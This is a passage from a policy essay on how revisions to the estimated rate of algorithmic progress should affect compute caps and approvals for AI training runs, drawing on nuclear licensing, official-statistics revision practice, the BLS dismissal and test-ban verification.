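The backfit rule was still in force in this form in July 2026, when the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the main final rule on reactor licensing, so the details of the American model may soon change.

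### When the limit comes from a treaty

A treaty that sets an international cap binds governments, which in turn issue approvals to developers. If an international body raises A from 9 to 36, each government must keep its developers below the new raw cap, but the developers' permits remain valid under national law until a national authority changes them.

A government could then face claims whether or not it stops the run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If it lets the run continue, other parties to the treaty may accuse it of a breach, and under the general law of treaties it can't use its own legislation as an excuse. If it stops the run, the developer may sue for compensation, and a developer with foreign owners may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty.

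The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for halting training runs. To carry out these halts, each government would need a national law that allowed it to stop runs it had already approved, and would have to pass that law before the first revision. A government that waited until a run was under way would be asking its legislature to act within weeks against a particular company, probably a large one.

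The treaty could avoid this conflict by applying each revision only to approvals given after it was announced. But a government that expected A to rise could then approve its own companies' largest runs beforehand. Rival governments would have the same incentive, so a revision meant to tighten the cap could lead first to a burst of oversized runs. The treaty could instead protect earlier approvals only up to a fixed multiple of K, and require every national permit to let the government cut a run above that multiple. Developers would then know when they applied for a permit that a revision might affect their runs.

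### What an approval can provide for in advance

Much of the uncertainty in these cases arose because nobody had settled beforehand what would happen if a figure or standard changed. An approval for a training run can settle this in a few sentences, leave it open, or guarantee that the original figure will apply.

| Approval | If A rises from 9 to 36 during the run | What the developer can rely on |
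|---|---|---|
| Silent about revisions | The general law applies, and the two sides may disagree about what it requires | Little, until a court decides |
| Guarantees A = 9 | The run continues to 3.6 × K | The whole run |
| Has a reopener | The authority reviews the run and may shorten it within stated limits | The smallest run that the limits allow |

If an approval doesn't state when it can be changed or withdrawn, the authority may be unable to prove its grounds for withdrawal before the run ends, and the developer may learn that a permit it thought was secure was always open to challenge. Developers with many chips gain most from this uncertainty, because they can finish a run before the legal dispute is settled.

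Many legal systems, including that of the EU, protect legitimate expectations, which are expectations an authority has created by its own assurances. An express guarantee that A will stay at 9 for a named run is about as clear as an assurance can be. But the authority must have the power to give it. In the air-permit cases, the EPA had told companies that the old standards would apply to them, and the courts cancelled the exemptions because the statute did not allow them. If a compute law required every run to satisfy the latest estimate, a guarantee from the authority might have no legal effect.

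The legislature could allow guarantees but limit what they cover. A guarantee might protect the training run while leaving the authority free to restrict the model's release. It might expire if the developer did not start training within three months, and it should not protect a developer that gave false information. Even with these limits, the public would bear the risk that the estimate is later revised upward, as it does under a vintage rule.

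A reopener divides the risk. It needs to name the event that triggers a review, the evidence that the authority may use, and the limits on what it may do. For the running example, a permit could include the following condition:

> The authority may review this approval if its estimate of A for the approval date rises above 18 before training ends. The new estimate must use the same measure of performance as the old one, and the authority must publish the data and method behind it. The developer may submit evidence about its own methods. The authority may order a pause of up to 14 days while it decides. It may then reduce the run, but not to less than half its approved size, and it may not penalise the developer for operations performed before the order.

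The trigger is 18, twice the original figure, so a revision to 15, as in the conference version of the study by Ho and colleagues, would not reopen the approval. The two sides only have to compare two published numbers, so they don't have to argue about whether the revision was a new fact or the correction of a mistake.

The requirement to use the same measure of performance keeps the authority from presenting a rule change as new evidence. But if researchers showed that loss badly understated progress, the authority could not use this condition to act on that finding. It would need a separate power from the legislature, and it might be right to leave that decision to elected politicians.

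The permitted pause would also affect developers differently depending on how many chips they use. Fourteen days is about 60% of the time the run would take on ten thousand H100s, but only about 6% on a thousand. If the ten thousand chips stay useful for four years, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $3 million of their value at 2025 prices. Because the permit itself provides for the pause, the authority could better answer a complaint from the developer that it had suspended a licence without notice, though a statute that expressly allowed such pauses would be safer still.

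The lower limit on the size of the run most clearly shows how risk is divided between the public and the developer. If A rises to 36, the developer can still complete 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the public accepts a model at 1.8 times the cap, K, instead of 3.6 times, and the developer loses at most half its run. If even one model at that level could be catastrophic, the authority should not offer this protection. It could instead let the condition reduce a run to K, or to its current size if it had already passed K, and perhaps pay the developer for the loss.

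Developers often ask for further permissions, and the authority can then apply new figures without reopening the original approval. The NRC uses the term "forward fitting" when a plant's owner requests a change and the Commission makes its consent conditional on a new requirement. A compute authority could do the same when a developer asks to extend a run or continue training a finished model. The developer could keep what it already had under the old figure, but any additional training would have to satisfy the new one.

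### Is a reopener compatible with legal certainty?

A developer could reasonably object that an approval with a reopener is hardly an approval. If a condition let the authority act "whenever the public interest requires", the developer would have almost no basis for planning. Lenders would charge more or refuse to finance the run, and small developers would suffer most.

The reply is that a known procedure also provides certainty. Companies routinely invest under conditions that may change, as long as they know what can change and how. A draft NRC directive makes this case for formal backfit reviews, which it says ensure "discipline, predictability" and a good use of both sides' resources. Under the sample condition, a developer does not know whether A will pass 18, but it knows that nothing will happen unless A does. It also knows how long a pause can last and how much of its run it can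 lose. A lender can estimate how likely a revision is and price the loan accordingly.

This reply is convincing only if the procedure is specific. Even under a detailed rule, with a cost test and a list of exceptions, Exelon spent 11 months on appeals about whether its regulator's earlier approvals had been mistakes of fact. A trigger that both sides can check, such as a published estimate above 18, would leave less to argue about. But it would also give the developer under review, its competitors, the authority itself and anyone else able to influence the published number much more reason to do so.

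## Who should revise the estimate, and on what calendar?

Whoever raises A from 9 to 36 cuts the raw cap by three-quarters, and so decides which companies may go ahead with their plans. Official statisticians have long dealt with a milder version of this problem, because their figures move financial markets and can embarrass governments. Many of their rules would suit a compute authority, but some would give developers time to get around a revision. The rules also offer limited protection against a government that dislikes the result.

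### Fixed dates, errors and archives

Statistical agencies set the dates of most revisions before they know what the revisions will be. In an International Monetary Fund paper, *Revisions Policy for Official Statistics*, Carson, Khawaja and Morrison (2003) argue that a published schedule reassures users that the government is not revising figures for political ends. A stable revision cycle was one of the few practices that every country in their sample followed. Carson et al. suggest saving up changes of concept and method and making them every four to six years, because frequent changes disrupt the series that people rely on.

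In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive Number 3* (1985) sets rules for the most important economic indicators. An agency must publish each year's release dates before the year begins. It must announce a new method at least three reports ahead for a monthly or quarterly series, and describe the method's effect when it releases the first affected figure. If its revisions keep going in the same direction, it must correct the bias. EU guidelines from the CMFB (2007), a committee of statisticians and central bankers, also call for advance notice of major revisions, with the main reasons and the expected date.

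Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has a separate procedure for mistakes because correcting them can't wait for the next scheduled revision. It corrects an error in the headline figures of a news release immediately, and a minor error elsewhere within 30 working days. It counts both mishandled data and wrong input data as errors.

A compute authority would need a narrower definition of an error, because an unscheduled correction could stop a training run within days. It could treat a change as an error only if reapplying the original method to the original data gives a different number. The authority would correct a mistyped figure the same day. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute would not reveal an error in this sense, because analysts had applied their methods properly to poor data, so its effect on A would wait for the next scheduled date.

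Agencies also need to keep the figures they replace. Eurostat stores successive vintages of the deficit figures that the EU uses to police government borrowing. It can arrange them in "triangle tables", and it separates revisions caused by new source data, changed methods and corrected errors. In the running example, where the authority learns in the third year that progress has been sixfold a year and not threefold, the triangle table for A would be:

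| A for | Published in year 1 | Published in year 2 | Published in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Year 2 | | 9 | 36 |
| Year 3 | | | 216 |

Each row shows how the authority revised the figure for one year, and the first number is the one applicants faced at the time. A court applying a vintage rule could look up the figure in force when a run was approved. After enough years, researchers could use the archive to test whether revisions reflect new information or correct measurement errors in earlier figures.

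### How often to update A

Waiting four to six years to change a method would be far too slow for A, because an error in the yearly growth rate compounds. If the estimate assumed threefold growth a year when the true rate was sixfold, it would be 64 times too low after six years.

The US directive also tells agencies to improve or delay a preliminary figure if its difference from the final one is usually large relative to the normal change between periods. A could easily fail this test, since in the running example it triples in a normal year and the revision quadruples it. But if the authority delayed the new figure, the old cap would stay in force while methods kept improving.

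Even an accurate figure goes out of date between updates. If A was exactly right at one update, a run that uses the whole raw cap on the last day before the next update would have the effective compute shown in the table.

| Time between updates | Progress of threefold a year | Progress of sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 × K | 6 × K |
| Three months | 1.3 × K | 1.6 × K |
| One month | 1.1 × K | 1.2 × K |

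Quarterly updates would remove most of the excess. Monthly updates would remove a little more, but few frontier models come out in a month, so chance differences between them could change the estimate a lot. The authority could instead publish a value for each day of the coming quarter in advance, rising at the estimated rate. The cap would then jump on the scheduled update date only if there was unexpected news.

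National accountants revise their estimates on several cycles, according to the IMF's manual on quarterly accounts. They use short-term statistics each quarter and fuller data each year, and periodically make larger changes when a census or new international guidelines require them. A compute authority could similarly add new models every quarter, check developers' compute records every year, and change its method every two years or so.

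Giving notice of a new method is more difficult. Three months' notice gives users of economic data time to criticise a proposal and adjust their models, but in that time a developer with ten thousand H100s could complete the example run almost four times. The authority could keep the notice period but calculate A under both the old and new methods until it ended, and apply the higher figure to new approvals. The drawback is that a developer whose plan fitted only under the new method would have to wait, though for at most three months.

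### Pressure on the people who make the estimate

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day (Lichtenberg, 2025). He claimed that she had "faked" the numbers, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*.

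He gave no evidence, and these figures are revised for an ordinary reason. Manning and Mance explain in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that the Bureau usually has only 9 to 16 days to collect employers' replies before it calculates the first estimate. It then collects late replies for another six weeks and recalculates the seasonal adjustment. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release.

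McEntarfer was dismissed in the second year of a four-year term, even though a federal rule described in *Fiscal Year 2024 News* (2024) required other agencies to "enable, support, and facilitate" the work of statistical agencies.

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the Bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. A long-serving deputy ran the Bureau in the meantime. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the Bureau in 2015, by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Hours before the vote, the Bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones over which McEntarfer had lost her job.

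The Bureau had therefore kept publishing unwelcome figures, and Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone had manipulated them. Baker (2026) notes in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that the Bureau's annual benchmark revision removed 898,000 jobs from the year to March 2025. The preliminary revision for the following year removed only 79,000.

The Bureau's capacity has suffered more visibly. After years of inadequate funding under both parties, it lost many experienced staff in 2025, and by one estimate more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It cut the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A government that disliked A could weaken the estimate in the same way without dismissing anyone. With fewer staff and less data, the authority would publish noisier figures that developers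 could dispute more easily.

Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method, and that the Bureau would announce it beforehand with the supporting research. A compute law could make both commitments legal duties. It could also separate the estimators from the officials who decide applications, so that nobody revises A to get a particular company's application approved or refused.

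Using several teams would offer further protection. If three teams estimated A at 9, 15 and 36, the law could use the middle figure, 15. Someone who pressed the highest team into reporting 5 could then lower the legal figure only to 9. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, want the US government to measure AI capabilities and adjust its compute rules accordingly, and would let third parties test companies' internal models. They suggest including private benchmarks, which are harder for developers to game.

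The law must also limit who sees the figure early, because a company that learned the new A a day ahead could hurry an application through. The US rules on early access followed a 1971 dispute over how the Nixon administration presented unemployment data, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*. Under the 1985 directive, agencies may give most outsiders a figure up to 30 minutes early, but the president receives it as soon as it is available. Other officials originally had to wait an hour after publication before commenting publicly, and Fortune (2026) reports that the wait is now 30 minutes.

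The exception for the president led to an early disclosure in January 2026, when Trump posted some of the next morning's jobs data on social media. The White House called this inadvertent and said it was reviewing its protocols, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. "When people give me things, I post them," Trump told reporters, as quoted by Newsday. A compute authority could avoid this problem by withholding the figure from everyone outside the estimating team, including the head of government, until it is published.

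### The nuclear test limit

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about an estimate used to judge whether one of them was breaking a treaty. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they had complied since 1976, although neither had ratified it.

American analysts could not measure Soviet explosions on site, so they inferred the yields from seismic waves. In simplified form, the relationship is:

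m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is the slope, and a depends on the rock the waves pass through. The rock under the American site in Nevada weakens the waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so an explosion of a given size looks larger in Kazakhstan. If b is 0.75, an analyst whose value of a was too low by 0.23 would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a slope measured on Meta's models to every other developer's models, which risks a similar error.

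In 1977 the Carter administration began to correct for the difference in geology. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critical 1984 account from the Heritage Foundation, reported that tests that had looked like violations of about 300 kilotons then appeared to comply. It presented the correction as a way to avoid challenging the Soviet Union and argued that the Soviets were probably cheating. The Reagan administration also described a number of Soviet tests as a likely violation.

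Most of the later evidence supported the correction. Seismologists who calibrated their estimates with seismic surface waves found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that analysts who neglected the geology had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly accused the Soviets of cheating. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reported that statistical studies had found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

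Access to test sites did more to end the dispute than arguments about the formula. In the Joint Verification Experiments, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ratification followed that December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the measures included seismic monitoring of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The protocols also allowed hydrodynamic measurement, which estimates yield from the shock wave close to the explosion.

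Thirteen years passed between the 1977 correction and the protocol. Critics could portray the correction as a political favour partly because the government that made it also had to decide whether to accuse the Soviet Union. Independent estimators might have been easier to believe. A compute treaty could also copy the exchange of data and let inspectors test a developer's methods at its data centre, so that an accusation of cheating would not depend entirely on a field-wide average.

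### One official for thirty days, then two governments

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, normally proposes changes to the treaty's technical rules. When "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may change the training thresholds immediately. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

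This is much faster than ordinary diplomacy, and it needs to be, because ten thousand H100s at half their rated speed can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit, in less than two and a half days. If the two governments took a month to agree, a developer could complete a dozen such runs in that time.

The draft's weakness is that the old, higher threshold returns on day 31 if one government refuses to confirm the Director-General's lower one, even if the evidence for lowering it was sound. The draft does not say whether the Director-General may then issue a new thirty-day order.

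The draft also requires inspectors from both countries to approve each run above 10²² FLOP, so a government that lost the argument about the upper threshold could still refuse individual runs. That would protect it, but the two governments could then end up disputing every run instead of a single number. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so if better methods made them dangerous and one government vetoed lowering that threshold, the other could not protect itself by refusing them.

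The treaty could reverse the default, so that an emergency change stayed in force until both governments agreed to replace it. But either government could then keep a mistaken figure in force indefinitely by refusing to replace it. A cap on effective compute allows a third option, because it separates an estimate, A, from a political choice, K. The technical body could revise A by a formula set in the treaty, and the governments could keep their vetoes over K. A government that disliked a new A would have to argue openly for a higher K.

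Governments could still put pressure on the estimators. Under the draft, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can end the term early. Recall would probably need both governments' consent, because the Council acts by consensus, so one president could not fire the Director-General alone, as Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025. But either government could block a second term or the budget. A single, longer term and funding fixed several years ahead would weaken both threats.

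### How developers respond to an expected revision

Applying early costs little compared with a training run, so even a developer with no firm plans may want an approval in hand before A rises. Suppose it thinks the chance of a revision that would rule out its run is p, the chance that it will actually want the run is q, and the run is worth V. An early approval is then worth about:

p × q × V

If p is 25%, q is 10% and V is $50 million, the approval is worth $1.25 million. Many developers could make the same calculation, and the authority would face a queue of speculative applications just before each scheduled revision.

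A deposit would discourage some speculative applicants without much effect on developers with firm plans. If a developer forfeits a deposit D when it doesn't use the approval, its expected loss is (1 − q) × D, where q is the probability that it uses the approval. If D is $2 million, a developer with a 10% chance of using the approval expects to lose $1.8 million, which is more than the approval is worth to it. A developer that is 90% sure expects to lose only $200,000 on an approval worth about $11 million. However, a startup may struggle to raise the deposit.

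Expiry dates limit how many approvals can be unused when A is revised. If an approval lapses after a month unless training has begun, only approvals granted in the past month can still be unused. The law must define "begun" carefully, because a developer could otherwise keep its approval by running a few chips for an hour. It could require the developer to complete a tenth of the planned operations within the month. In the running example, a thousand H100s could do that in just over three weeks, but a developer with 500 would need more than a month.

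To deal with the last-minute rush, the authority could stop granting approvals when it begins to calculate A and resume when it publishes the result. If each quarterly calculation took a week, approvals would stop for about 8% of the year. Developers would know the cut-off date and apply before it, so a cut-off works best if approvals expire soon after they are granted. For an unscheduled correction, the cut-off has to take effect as soon as the authority announces the review.

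None of these remedies prevents developers from improving models they have already trained. Pollution rules that apply only to new plants give owners a reason to keep old ones running. A developer with a grandfathered model has a similar reason to keep building on it, so limits on further training matter more after an upward revision.

Developers can also influence the revision itself through what they disclose. Suppose three companies have each trained a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with reference-year methods. Analysts believe each used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so they set A at 9. The companies actually used 10²⁶, 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so their true efficiency factors are 27, 9 and 3. Their geometric mean, the appropriate average for errors that multiply, is also 9.

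The third company gains by disclosing its figure, because that lowers A and loosens the cap, while the first gains by staying silent. If only the third discloses, analysts will use 9, 9 and 3, and A falls to 6.2. The raw cap then rises from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the third company's disclosure was truthful. Under a cap, voluntary disclosure would therefore tend to lower A.

Mandatory reporting would remove this bias if auditors could check the reports. The Bureau already benefits from compulsory records, using unemployment-insurance data to correct a jobs survey with falling response rates. Manning and Mance say these records reach the Bureau's sampling list seven to nine months late. A compute authority could get its data sooner by requiring a report within weeks of each large run. The draft treaty would go further and require reports before training. Scher and colleagues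 expect its monitoring of medium-sized runs to reveal some of the algorithmic progress that occurs despite the bans. Because those runs use at most 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring them could miss techniques that help mainly at larger scales.

The reports would have to be confidential, or each company would learn how efficient its rivals are. But with only a few companies at the frontier, the published estimate can reveal some of this. In the example, if all three companies report truthfully, A is 9. The first company knows its own factor is 27, so it can work out that the other two factors multiply to 27. If it already knows one of them, it can calculate the other. The authority could round A to make this harder, but rounding 9.4 up to 10 would reduce the raw cap by 6% and could make a lawful run unlawful.
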